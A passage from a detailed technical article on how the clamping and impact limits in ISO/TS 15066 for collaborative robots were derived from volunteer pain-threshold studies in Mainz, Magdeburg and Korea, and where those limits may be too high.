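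Muttray and colleagues consider the peak pressures good enough for setting limits from a group, though not for judging one person. This is reasonable for the median, since random errors largely cancel out, but less so for higher percentiles. Random errors spread the readings out and raise the upper ones, so a limit based on the 75th percentile of noisy data will tend to be too high. The worst case is the thigh in the different-examiner test, which included only 20 people. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, those figures imply a limit about a sixth too high.

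### Sixteen bruises

Examiners checked the skin after each press to address the open question of whether pain begins before injury. In 12,047 measurements, they saw 173 cases of reddening, which usually faded within minutes, along with 12 grazes and 16 bruises. Most bruises were 1 to 2 cm across. The largest, about 3 by 4 cm, appeared on the thigh of a woman who had earlier pressed the button far too late.

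The 16 bruises work out to about one for every 750 presses, but they occurred in 10 of 101 people (the team had replaced one volunteer after she bruised). Eight of the ten were women, and 15 of the 16 bruises were on the thigh or calf.

No bruise or graze appeared after the first press at a point. Muttray and colleagues infer that the damage builds up with repeated presses, and conclude that pain onset is a safe limit for clamping healthy people. A cobot is unlikely to trap the same part of the same worker twice in quick succession, because the employer has to investigate the first incident.

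This conclusion holds for people pressed up to their own threshold, but a shared limit lets a robot press the most sensitive people well beyond theirs. A 65-year-old woman in the study signalled pain at her pelvis at 14 N in the first round and 19 N in the second, and then had a bruise. The 75th percentile at that spot on the body was 52 N, and ISO later used the 75th percentile for its pressure limits. Nobody knows what 52 N would have done to her, because the plunger withdrew whenever she pressed the button.

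### Who and what the experiment left out

The 60 volunteers who weren't metalworkers were students and staff of the university, and people they knew. Half of all the volunteers were under 32. The researchers excluded anyone with a condition that might affect pain or make pressing risky, such as diabetes, chronic pain, brittle bones or pregnancy, and anyone taking aspirin or other drugs that reduce clotting. These precautions were sensible, but many people with such conditions go to work, and Muttray and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to people who are ill.

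Some people also declined to take part, saying they were afraid of pain. On a personality questionnaire, 77 of the 100 volunteers scored below average for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. Muttray and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because people who work with cobots are probably also less afraid of a slight squeeze. That may be true of metalworkers, who choose a trade with frequent knocks, but it is less convincing for someone whose employer puts a cobot next to them in a laboratory or a packing room. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), an information sheet for industry, calls the volunteers "a representative collective", which is a stronger claim than the recruitment supports.

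The experiment tested only slow clamping by one hard, rounded square, not impacts. The final report says nothing was yet known about pain thresholds for clamping by soft objects. The volunteers knew the press was coming and could stop it at any moment. A worker caught by a robot has neither advantage and might find the same force more painful, though the study did not test this.

### Leaving the limit to the committee

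Muttray and colleagues warn that the forces and pressures, although expressed in physical units, are indirect measures of what people feel. Most of the variation in force came from the volunteers rather than the equipment, so a better machine would not remove it.

They also declined to propose a limit, which they considered the responsibility of ISO's committee. They did advise using the readings from the non-dominant side, ignoring age, and taking account of peak pressure when a robot might touch someone with an edge. But they let the committee decide whether the lower thresholds of women, or of people outside the metal industry, should affect the limits. Their report gives a range of percentiles to choose from, as well as ranges estimated with a statistical model.

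The force limit depends heavily on how many people it is meant to protect from pain. With this plunger, a limit of 14 N at the belly would spare about nine in ten volunteers any pain, 27 N would spare half, and 47 N would spare only one in ten.

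## How the 2016 ISO specification turned measurements into limits

ISO's robot committee began work on rules for cobots in 2010, before the Mainz experiment started. The committee had members from 24 countries, including people from the leading cobot manufacturers, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, an e-book from Robotiq, which makes robot grippers. ISO published the rules in February 2016 as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The limits are in its Annex A, and DGUV reprinted them in 2017 with notes on where each column came from.

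The annex covers the same 29 body points that the Mainz researchers pressed, and groups them into 12 regions. For clamping, each point has a pressure limit and each region has a force limit. The pressure and force limits for impact are multiples of these clamping limits. Only the clamping pressure limits come directly from the Mainz measurements.

### Pressure limits at the third quartile

The committee set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the peak pressures at which the Mainz volunteers first felt pain. At the belly, for example, the limit is 140 N/cm², while the median volunteer felt pain at 84 N/cm². At the back of the non-dominant hand, the limit is 190 N/cm² and the median was 141 N/cm². All 29 limits are multiples of ten, so the committee presumably rounded them.

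*Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why the specification uses pain rather than injury. Nobody had accurate data on the pressures that cause mild injuries, and experiments to collect it would raise ethical problems. Pain also begins at a lower pressure than mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

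Neither reason explains the choice of the third quartile. The second reason would better support a lower percentile, because most people's pain thresholds are below the third quartile.

DGUV's notes state that the limits are third quartiles but don't explain why. The committee may have thought that slight pain was acceptable in a contact that should be rare, and that lower limits would make many robots too slow to be useful. Both arguments would be reasonable, but they are guesses. A DGUV presentation in *Digital manufacturing*, Zimmermann (2024), still described the load limit as the 75th percentile of the pain threshold.

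To spare nine in ten volunteers any pain at the belly, the committee would have had to set the limit at 40 N/cm², the 10th percentile of the Mainz peak pressures. That is less than a third of the limit it chose.

### Force limits carried over from 2009

DGUV says that its institute IFA derived the force limits, by contrast, from a survey of 180 literature sources. The table compares the 2016 limits with BGIA's 2009 limits for seven body regions. Where a region contains several body points, the 2016 pressure limit is a range.

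| Body region | Clamping force (N): 2009 | 2016 | Impact force (N): 2009 | 2016 | Pressure (N/cm²): 2009 | 2016, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 175 | none | 30 | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 90 | none | 20 | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 140 | 210 | 280 | 45 | 120–170 |
| Belly | 110 | 110 | 160 | 220 | 35 | 140 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 150 | 190 | 300 | 50 | 190–220 |
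| Hand and fingers | 135 | 140 | 180 | 280 | 60 | 190–300 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220 | 250 | 440 | 80 | 220–250 |

Six of the seven regions have the same clamping force limit as in 2009, and the limit for the hand is 5 N higher. The larynx, for which BGIA had set a limit of 35 N, is no longer in the table. DGUV says a robot must never touch it.

Several accounts, including Robotiq's, credit the force limits to the Mainz experiment, and DGUV's own page on the pain threshold map says that both the force and the pressure limits from Mainz went into the specification. But the numbers fit DGUV's notes better. Besides the match with 2009, the force limit of 110 N for the belly is higher than any Mainz volunteer's pain threshold on the belly, so it can't be a percentile of those readings.

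The pressure limits are therefore based on the onset of pain, and the force limits on the onset of injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study from Magdeburg, says that the specification allows no load beyond the onset of pain. The committee had no measurements showing that its force limits met this requirement for broad, blunt contact, where they apply.

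The description of the injury endpoint also became stricter, though the figures hardly changed. In 2009 BGIA allowed injuries up to category 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which includes bruises. In its 2017 notes, DGUV said the force limits refer to injuries below category 1. Perhaps the 2009 figures were low enough to meet the stricter description, but the committee did not recalculate most of them to check.

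The pressure limits rose to between 2.7 and 5.5 times their 2009 values. This is surprising, because changing the endpoint from injury to pain ought to lower a limit. The choice of percentile probably explains much of the rise. If BGIA's 2009 figures refer to peak pressure, several of them are close to the 10th percentile of the Mainz readings: 35 against 40 N/cm² at the belly, 50 against 53 at the shoulder muscle, and 60 against 74 at the back of the hand. Setting the limits at the 10th percentile would have kept these three fairly close to their 2009 values.

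### Doubling the limits for impact

In ten of the annex's 12 regions, the impact limit is twice the clamping limit, for both force and pressure. For the chest, for example, the force limit is 140 N for clamping and 280 N for impact.

In its notes, DGUV traces the factor of two to a 1997 paper on pain tolerance by a Japanese group that included Ikeda and Sugimoto, and to a 2003 paper by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. According to DGUV, the literature supports a factor of at least two, and usually more, so two should be conservative.

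This may well be right, but two papers are thin support for a factor that applies to ten body regions. The Japanese group studied the most pain people would tolerate, while the committee applied the factor to pressures at which pain begins and to forces meant to prevent injury. BGIA, which had also surveyed the literature, set impact limits only 1.14 to 1.5 times its clamping limits. Switching to a factor of two raised the impact force limit by a third at the chest and by three quarters at the thigh. The Mainz researchers had tested no impacts, so their data could not show which factor was better.

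The specification gives clamping limits for the head and face but no multiplier, and instead aims to prevent contact. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices* (2017), a review on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, quotes the rule that contact with the skull, forehead, larynx, eyes, ears or face "shall be prevented whenever reasonably practicable". The review warns readers to interpret "reasonably practicable" with great care.

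Under DGUV's more specific guidance, the workplace layout should rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If the layout can't fully guarantee this, engineers must minimize such contact and measure it. An engineer who measures a bump to the forehead can then compare it only with the 130 N clamping limit, because BGIA's 175 N impact limit was dropped.

### A specification, not yet a standard

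ISO publishes a technical specification when it expects the material to become a standard but does not yet consider it mature. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group, said in Control Design that such a document was "not quite ready for primetime". Lasse Kieffer of Universal Robots told Robotiq that the committee could have made the 2016 specification a standard if it had been extremely certain about the content, but chose not to.

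Annex A has a weaker status than the main text because it is "informative", which in ISO's terms means that it offers guidance and does not set requirements as a "normative" section would. ISO's introduction to the specification states that the limits "are expected to evolve in future editions". According to the MachineBuilding.net review, clause A.3.6 of the annex also notes that the body model has limitations and that research is continuing.

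Most of the limits were provisional because no complete set of verified limits existed when the committee published the specification, as Fraunhofer IFF (2019) explains. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* identifies the provisional limits as those for impact and for clamping by blunt surfaces. The committee intended to replace them once better data became available.

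In practice, people gave the figures more authority than their status suggests. Elena Dominguez of the safety company Pilz told Robotiq that a company following the specification could say it had a safe system. Jeff Fryman, a former director of standards development at the US robotics trade association, welcomed having a document he could point to for limits. ISO's earlier standards had given engineers no such figures, so it isn't surprising that they treated the new ones as firm.

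### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer programs a robot's speed, and cannot directly program how hard it will hit someone. The specification therefore includes a way to convert a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the flesh. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

1. The robot, with mass $m_R$, approaches at speed $v$. The body part, with mass $m_H$, is at rest.
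2. On contact, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The flesh is most compressed at the moment when both are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$.
3. By then the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot started with. The difference is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ is a combined mass given by

$$\frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}.$$

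4. This energy has gone into compressing the flesh. For a stiffness $k$ and a force $F$, it equals $F^2/2k$, as in BGIA's spring model.
5. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

For example, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg might bump into someone's chest, which has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) report in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification gives the back a mass of 40 kg, and we can use the same figure for the chest because both are part of the trunk. The combined mass is then 8 kg, since 1/40 + 1/10 = 1/8.

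With BGIA's 2009 impact limit of 210 N, the highest permitted speed is

$$v = \frac{210}{\sqrt{8 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.47 \text{ m/s}.$$

Under the specification's impact limit of 280 N, the robot can move at about 0.63 m/s, roughly half walking pace. Setting the impact limit at twice the clamping limit therefore lets the robot move a third faster than the 2009 table would have allowed.

When the contact area is small, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. At the breastbone, the pressure limit for impacts is 240 N/cm² (twice 120), so for contact areas below about 1.2 cm² the robot reaches it before reaching the 280 N force limit. Below that size, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed if pressure spreads evenly.

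The derivation is sound as physics, but body parts are attached to one another, and the masses in the specification only roughly allow for this. Zanella and colleagues note that a typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the specification uses 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot easily pull a leg away. The only source on body mass in ISO's bibliography is a 1988 US Army report on male military aviators, who are not typical of a factory's workforce.

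### When a trapped hand counts as free

The calculation also depends on whether the body part can move away. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification defines the two kinds of contact, clamping and impact, inconsistently. An early definition depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while a later one also refers to how long the contact lasts. If a robot pins a hand against a table, detects the collision and backs away within half a second, the hand's inability to recoil suggests clamping, but the brief contact suggests impact.

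The speed limit changes a lot with the interpretation. The specification gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. For the same 10 kg robot:

- If the engineer treats the contact as an impact with a free hand, the limit is 280 N and the robot may move at 1.36 m/s.
- If the engineer keeps the impact limit but treats the hand as immovable, the combined mass rises from 0.57 kg to 10 kg and the speed falls to 0.32 m/s.
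- If the engineer treats the hand as immovable and also applies the clamping limit of 140 N, the speed is 0.16 m/s.

The fastest of these speeds is more than eight times the slowest. Kirschner and colleagues think it most realistic to treat such a contact as brief but the hand as immovable. This seems right, since a pinned hand still can't move away, even if the robot will soon retreat. Zanella and colleagues also recommend the immovable-body calculation whenever a robot might trap someone.

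### How heavy is a robot arm?

The robot's effective mass is also hard to determine. The whole arm does not hit a person with its full weight, because some parts are moving slowly or in other directions. The specification estimates the effective mass as

$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L,$$

where $M$ is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the mass of its tool and workpiece. A robot with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 10 kg.

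The formula is easy to use, but it leaves out the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, which both affect the effective mass. Similarly, a door feels much heavier if you push it near the hinge than near the handle, although its mass is the same.

Engineers can calculate a more accurate value from a detailed model of the arm:

$$m_{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{q}) = \frac{1}{\mathbf{u}^{\mathsf{T}} \Lambda^{-1}(\mathbf{q})\, \mathbf{u}}.$$

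Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the set of joint positions, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction of the blow, and the matrix $\Lambda$ describes how strongly the arm resists being pushed in each direction at the point of contact. The result changes as the robot moves.

Published criticism mostly says that the simple formula makes robots too slow. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes the formula's results as conservative because it overestimates the effective mass, which lowers the permitted speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) says the mass estimate is often inaccurate and can be far too high.

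The formula can also err in the other direction, which is more worrying. Zanella and colleagues point out that in some postures the true effective mass is higher than the formula's estimate, so the calculated speed is too high. A safety formula that is usually too strict can still be unsafe in particular cases, and its users can't tell which ones without doing the detailed calculation.

In the chest example, the permitted speed is 0.84 m/s for an effective mass of 5 kg, 0.63 m/s for 10 kg and 0.48 m/s for 20 kg. Because mass appears under a square root in the formula, a twofold error in the mass changes the speed by only about a quarter to a third.

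The better formula needs the masses of the robot's moving parts, which a buyer may not know. Kirschner and colleagues studied four commercial cobots and found reliable manufacturer figures for only one. For two others they used earlier researchers' estimates, and for the fourth they used the robot's total mass, which they expected to be too high.

### Testing a finished robot

These calculations help an engineer plan, but DGUV generally expects measurements on the finished installation. The spring and pad in the measuring device imitate a particular body region. Most of the springs have the stiffness values from BGIA's 2009 table, and the pads range from 7 mm of fairly hard material to 21 mm of much softer material for the belly.

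DGUV found that switching springs changed the measured force only slightly. DGUV therefore lets engineers use the 75 N/mm spring for every body region, as the worst case, if the robot cannot reach the head or neck.

To prepare a test, the engineer picks the contacts judged possible in the risk assessment. The engineer must switch off any speed or force setting that is not a certified safety function, or assume it will fail, since it might not work in a real accident. During the collision, the device records the force at least 1,000 times a second. For clamping, the engineer compares the lasting force and pressure with the clamping limits, and any brief peak at the start with the impact limits. For a bump in free space, the engineer checks only the peak.

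If either force or pressure is too high, the engineer first reduces the robot's speed and force settings. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs a larger or softer surface. DGUV says clamping of hands and forearms usually determines the design, and the pressure under the edges of tools and workpieces usually determines whether the robot passes.

The device stays fixed even in tests of free impact because this makes results easier to reproduce, but a real body part would move away. In the spring model, a 10 kg robot hits a fixed device about 12% harder than it hits a free chest, but more than four times as hard as it hits a free hand. A robot that passes such a test with the hand's impact limit would therefore stay well below that limit in a free collision with a hand, and one that fails might still have been acceptable.

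Sirris, a Belgian research centre for industry, notes that the specification sets limits and calculation methods but gives no specific guidance on testing. The US robotics trade association published its own test methods in RIA (2018), where it also warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box". ISO registered a project on a common test method, ISO/PAS 5672, after a proposal from Denmark, with a first meeting planned for October 2021.

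In DGUV's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation*, IFA applied identical loads to three types of measuring device in several variants, and the results generally differed by 5% to 10%. This exceeded the manufacturers' stated measurement error, which covered only the electronics. The differences came from mechanical properties, and the device's moving parts and the stiffness of its mounting also affected the signal.

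For a chest impact at the limit of 280 N, a 5% to 10% difference is 14 to 28 N. A robot could pass with one device and fail with another, and a company could in principle choose the device that gives lower readings. IFA used its results to improve a set of free test protocols, which DGUV's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) describes.

Laboratories can also differ in how they set up a test, even with identical devices. Companies that wanted to check their own robots still had no clear procedure to follow, so *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests* (Scibilia, Valori et al., 2021) compared laboratories to see how much results vary when the same test is run under slightly different conditions. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur, 2021) proposed three rounds of comparisons between laboratories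 for the same reason.

Better test methods would make results fairer and more consistent, but a 10% disagreement between devices is small compared with the effect of choosing a different percentile or interpretation of "clamping".

### What settled each step

| Step | Settled by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base the pressure limits on pain | Judgement | Little data on mild injury, and ethical limits on collecting it |
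| Find the pressures at which pain begins | Data and a model | 100 volunteers, with some peak pressures estimated |
| Set the limit at the third quartile | Judgement | No reason in DGUV's notes |
| Set the clamping force limits | Judgement, informed by data | Literature survey, mostly unchanged since 2009 |
| Double the limits for impact | Judgement, informed by data | Two earlier publications |
| Give no impact limit for the head and face | Judgement | Preference for preventing contact |
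| Convert force into speed | Model | Two masses and a spring |
| Estimate the robot's effective mass | Model | Half the moving mass plus the load |
| Check the finished robot | Data | Measurements that differ by 5–10% between devices |

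## The Magdeburg and Korean studies that measured again

ISO's committee meant to replace most of its 2016 limits once better data arrived, and work on that data had already begun. In April 2015 an ethics committee in Magdeburg approved the first of three studies by the engineering institute Fraunhofer IFF and doctors from the city's university. The German accident insurers paid for the studies, as they had for the Mainz experiment.

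According to *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019), the institute tested people because it had already gone through more than 800 sources and found only a few studies of impacts mild enough to be relevant.

By October 2019 the researchers had tested 112 people at 28 body points and collected about 29,000 readings. They mainly wanted to measure the limits for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces, which the committee had taken from the literature. They also repeated part of the Mainz experiment to check their own methods. The results of that check led them to reject the Mainz pressure limits, the only limits in the specification that came directly from an experiment on volunteers.

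### Pressing and striking

For clamping, the Magdeburg team used the same type of machine as the Mainz team. An experimenter turned a crank that pushed a plunger forward at about 1 mm per second, and the volunteer pressed a switch when slight pain began. For impacts, the team built a pendulum that swung a weight of roughly 6 or 16 kg into the volunteer at up to 1.25 m/s.

Each machine could carry either of two contact shapes. The team used a copy of the hard Mainz plunger to find pressure limits and a foam disc 30 mm across, which spread the load over about 7 cm², to find force limits.

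Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part being tested still. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense their muscles just before a blow. The team began with arms and legs, and moved to the trunk and head only after finding that pain began well below the forces that cause injury.

The doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle because a blow there could disturb vital nerves and make the volunteer faint. The neck limits are therefore estimates, scaled up from a nearby point. Behrens and Pliske used the jaw muscle in their 2019 report, which gave a clamping pressure of 30 N/cm² for the neck. For their 2022 journal paper, the researchers used the temple instead, which doubled the estimate to 60 N/cm² with no new measurements.

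With the foam disc, the third quartile of pain onset was below ISO's clamping force limit at 18 of the 28 points. At the belly, for example, it was 63 N, compared with a limit of 110 N. The ten points where it was above the limit were all on the hand or lower leg. Many of ISO's force limits therefore allow pain, although the specification was supposed to keep every contact below its onset. This isn't surprising, because the limits came from an attempt to prevent injury.

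### A threshold between two blows

A volunteer can stop a clamping test the moment it hurts, but an impact is over in a fraction of a second. So the team had to strike each volunteer repeatedly, about five seconds apart and at a slightly higher speed each time, until the volunteer said "stop".

This gives two readings for each person: the force of the last blow that did not hurt, $L$, and the force of the first one that did, $R$. The true threshold is somewhere between them. The team recorded the midpoint, with special rules for the two cases in which one of the readings is missing:

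$$z = \begin{cases} R/2 & \text{if the very first blow hurts} \\ L & \text{if even the fastest blow does not hurt} \\ (L+R)/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recorded threshold is 85 N if a blow of 80 N did not hurt and the next one, at 90 N, did. Someone who felt pain at a first blow of 60 N gets a threshold of 30 N, which is little more than a guess. Someone who felt no pain at any blow gets a threshold that is too low, which is a cautious error.

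The possible error depends on the size of the steps. The pendulum's speed rose by 0.05 m/s at each step, or by 0.01 m/s in tests on the head. If the chest has the stiffness that BGIA gave it (25 N/mm), each step with the heavier weight adds about 32 N under the spring model, so a midpoint could be off by up to 16 N. That error is large for one person, but errors in both directions should largely cancel out across a group.

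### Fitting a curve and choosing a workforce

Most of the impact results come from groups of 20 or 40 people. In a group of 20, only five are above the 75th percentile, so one or two unusual volunteers can move it noticeably. To set its proposed limits, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* therefore fits a smooth curve to all the readings at each point and uses the curve's 75th percentile. It uses a log-logistic distribution, a lopsided bell shape with a long upper tail, because that fitted most of the data best.

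The curve also allows for the difference between men and women. If $x$ is the share of men in the workforce, the load at which a fraction $q$ of people feel pain is

$$y_q = \exp\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \alpha \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the typical threshold for women, $\beta_1$ is how much higher men's thresholds are, and $\alpha$ describes how widely people differ. At points where sex made no reliable difference, the researchers set $\beta_1$ to zero.

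They chose $x = 0.7$, which represents a workforce that is 70% male. Women hold less than 30% of jobs in European manufacturing, so this value is slightly more protective than the actual average.

For blunt clamping of the shoulder muscle, the fitted values are $\beta_0 = 3.96$, $\beta_1 = 0.40$ and $\alpha = 0.32$. The 75th percentile is then about 75 N for a workforce of women only, 111 N for men only and 99 N for the assumed mixture, which the researchers rounded to a limit of 100 N. According to the same curve, a robot pressing with 100 N would hurt about 88% of women and 68% of men. The limit is therefore not at the 75th percentile for either group, and it protects a smaller share of workers in a factory that employs mostly women.

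### Similar forces, different pressures

The Magdeburg researchers checked their methods against Mainz's by pressing the copied plunger against a control group of 11 people. The results should have been close if the two laboratories were measuring the same thing.

They were fairly close for force. The table compares the control group's medians with the Mainz medians.

| Body point | Median force (N): Mainz | Magdeburg | Median peak pressure (N/cm²): Mainz | Magdeburg |
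|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 15 | 14 | 66 | 26 |
| Belly muscle | 27 | 19 | 84 | 25 |
| Shoulder muscle | 40 | 31 | 122 | 47 |
| Thigh muscle | 52 | 53 | 125 | 50 |
| Index fingertip, non-dominant hand | 58 | 47 | 185 | 53 |
| Middle of forehead | 38 | 32 | 95 | 64 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 44 | 36 | 141 | 135 |

Volunteers in both cities signalled pain at almost the same force on the thigh, but the peak pressure in Mainz was two and a half times as high.

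The limits differ in the same way, because they are third quartiles of the same pressure readings. The Mainz limit for the jaw muscle is 110 N/cm², and Magdeburg's would be 30. The figures are 140 and 40 at the belly, and 260 and 70 at the palm of the non-dominant hand. The laboratories mostly agree much more closely where bone lies just under the skin, with 130 and 110 N/cm² at the forehead, and 210 and 240 at the pelvic bone. The pelvic bone is the only one of the 28 points where Magdeburg's figure is higher, and the fitted curve later lowered that figure to 140.

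Behrens and Pliske wrote that they "do not believe" the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommended their own figures for future standards. The Magdeburg journal paper and the 2019 Mainz one nonetheless share an author, M. Umbreit, who worked for the insurer that initiated the Magdeburg studies.

### Why the pressures might differ

Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with a control group of only 11. The journal paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each fitted limit. The interval runs from 23 to 62 N/cm² at the jaw muscle, where the Mainz limit is 110, and from 45 to 78 at the palm, where the Mainz limit is 260. The paper merges the points on the left and right hands, which leaves 24 points, and the Mainz limit is above the whole interval at 20 of them. The forehead, the pelvic bone and the back of the hand are exceptions, so the laboratories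 may not disagree there.

More sensitive volunteers could account for some of the difference between the Magdeburg and Mainz results at the belly, but for hardly any of it at the thigh or jaw. The Mainz group may have been less sensitive because it included 40 metalworkers, who tended to have higher thresholds. But people who are more sensitive to pain should signal it at a lower force as well as a lower pressure. At the belly, Magdeburg's median force was about 30% lower than Mainz's, while its median pressure was 70% lower.

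The same reasoning applies to differences in procedure. In Mainz the force rose by 5 N per second at most points, whereas in Magdeburg the plunger moved at a steady speed. On average it sank 48 mm into the belly before pain began, which took most of a minute. The Mainz machine would have reached the same force in about six seconds. Earlier research suggests that loading speed affects when people feel pain, so the Magdeburg study did not quite repeat the Mainz protocol. But the difference in loading speed should also have affected the forces, and they were similar.

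The remaining difference is how each laboratory measured pressure. Both used a film that did not cover the plunger's corners, so they estimated the missing pressures and rescaled the result to match the measured force. The Mainz team extended the trend of nearby readings into the corner, while the Magdeburg team interpolated between the readings on either side. If the last reading on each side is 40 N/cm², a straight line between them gives 40 in the corner, while extending a rising trend might give 60.

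This fits the pattern of the disagreement, since the Mainz team had found that pressure over muscle was highest around the corners. But in this example the Mainz method raises the peak by only 50%, and rescaling to keep the total force the same would reduce that difference. Some of the gaps are more than threefold, so the corner estimates probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

The film may be unreliable on soft tissue. It has a range of 1,200 N/cm², which the recording system in Magdeburg divided into 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced, each level is nearly 5 N/cm². At the median pain threshold for the belly, the average pressure under the plunger was only about 9 N/cm², or two levels. Large parts of the film may have registered almost nothing, and rescaling would then have assigned the missing force to the few cells that responded. According to the Magdeburg researchers, both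 laboratories used the same kind of film, so this error could have distorted either laboratory's results.

We can also compare the peak pressure with the average pressure, which is the force divided by the plunger's area. Based on the medians in the table, the Mainz peak was about six times the average at both the belly and the back of the hand. In Magdeburg it was about seven times the average at the back of the hand, but less than three times at the belly. Soft flesh should spread a load more evenly than a thin layer of skin over bone, so the Magdeburg figures are more plausible.

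*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* makes this argument with a more dramatic example. The Mainz team had published a pressure threshold of 335 N/cm² for the belly. If at least 1 cm² of the plunger carried the load evenly, reaching that pressure would take about 335 N, but the team reported only 36 N.

This comparison partly reflects what looks like a labelling error. *Pressure pain thresholds*, the 2019 journal paper from Mainz, gives 335 N/cm² as an 80th percentile, but the Magdeburg researchers noticed that its 80th percentiles for pressure are identical to the 90th percentiles in the 2014 final report. The final report gives the 90th percentile for force at the belly as 47 N, so 36 N probably belongs to a lower percentile, and 47 N is the fairer comparison. Even then, the whole force would have to pass through about 0.14 cm², or 7% of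 the plunger's face. That is hard to believe of a belly, though not impossible if the corners carried nearly all the force.

The labelling error does not affect ISO's limits, which are third quartiles and were already published. But anyone who took a new limit from the 2019 paper would protect only half as many people from pain as they intended.

Nobody has established what the pressure in the corners was. The Magdeburg researchers began to simulate it on a computer, but the work was too complex for their budget. They concede that they don't know whether such estimates, including their own, are correct. They also point out that force and peak pressure were strongly correlated in their control group, but this is weak support because, as in Mainz, the rescaling helps to produce the correlation.

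### Two Korean trials of clamping

Park and colleagues at Kyung Hee University in South Korea also tested clamping. They pressed 90 men at 15 of the Mainz points, using a plunger that had the same area as the one in Mainz and moved at 1 mm per second. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points, with a hard square probe for pressure and a soft cylinder for force.

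The table gives the third quartile of peak pressure at pain onset in N/cm². The Mainz column is also ISO's clamping limit.

| Body point | Mainz | Magdeburg | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 30 | not tested | 23 |
| Belly muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 119 | 88 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 94 | 71 |
| Calf muscle | 210 | 80 | 99 | 52 |
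| Middle of forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 | 180 | 234 | 148 |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 240 | not tested | 122 |

Park and colleagues found lower values than the Mainz study at 14 of their 15 points. The exception was the back of the hand, where their repeated measurements also agreed least. Han and colleagues found lower values at all 29 points.

Both trials tested only men, who generally have higher pain thresholds than women, so their results should have been higher than a mixed group's. The Mainz volunteers had stopped at the first slight pain, but Park and colleagues told theirs to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. Despite both differences, the Korean pressures over soft tissue were well below the Mainz figures.

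The Magdeburg researchers made a similar comparison at the 90th percentile, adjusting their own figures to match the mix of men and women in each study. On average, the Mainz pressures were about 2.8 times the Magdeburg pressures, and those of Park and colleagues were about 1.2 times the Magdeburg pressures. The Magdeburg researchers could not tell whether Park and colleagues had also needed to estimate pressures that their film had missed.

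The Korean trials therefore support the Magdeburg results at body sites over muscle and fat. They support them less at sites over bone, where the two German laboratories' results are closer to each other than to those of Han and colleagues. At the forehead and the pelvic bone, the 2022 trial found about half the pressure that the German laboratories had found. The two Korean teams also share members, so their trials are not fully independent.

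On this evidence, ISO's clamping pressure limits for soft tissue are probably too high for the percentile they are supposed to represent, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 4. The right replacements are less clear. Magdeburg's proposed figures come from 11 people and a film with the same limitations, which is a weak basis for a standard that covers millions of workers. A better test would use a plunger with sensors across its whole face and a group as large as the one in Mainz.

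### How much harder can an impact be?

ISO's committee had set impact limits at twice the clamping limits, based on two earlier papers. The Magdeburg team measured both impact and clamping. The table shows the team's third quartiles for the foam disc, rounded as in the 2019 report, beside ISO's impact limits.

| Body point | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Ratio | ISO impact limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
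| Breastbone | 90 | 110 | 1.2 | 280 |
| Belly muscle | 60 | 80 | 1.3 | 220 |
| Shoulder muscle | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 300 |
| Thigh muscle | 160 | 220 | 1.4 | 440 |
| Calf muscle | 150 | 280 | 1.9 | 260 |
| Index fingertip, non-dominant hand | 160 | 410 | 2.6 | 280 |

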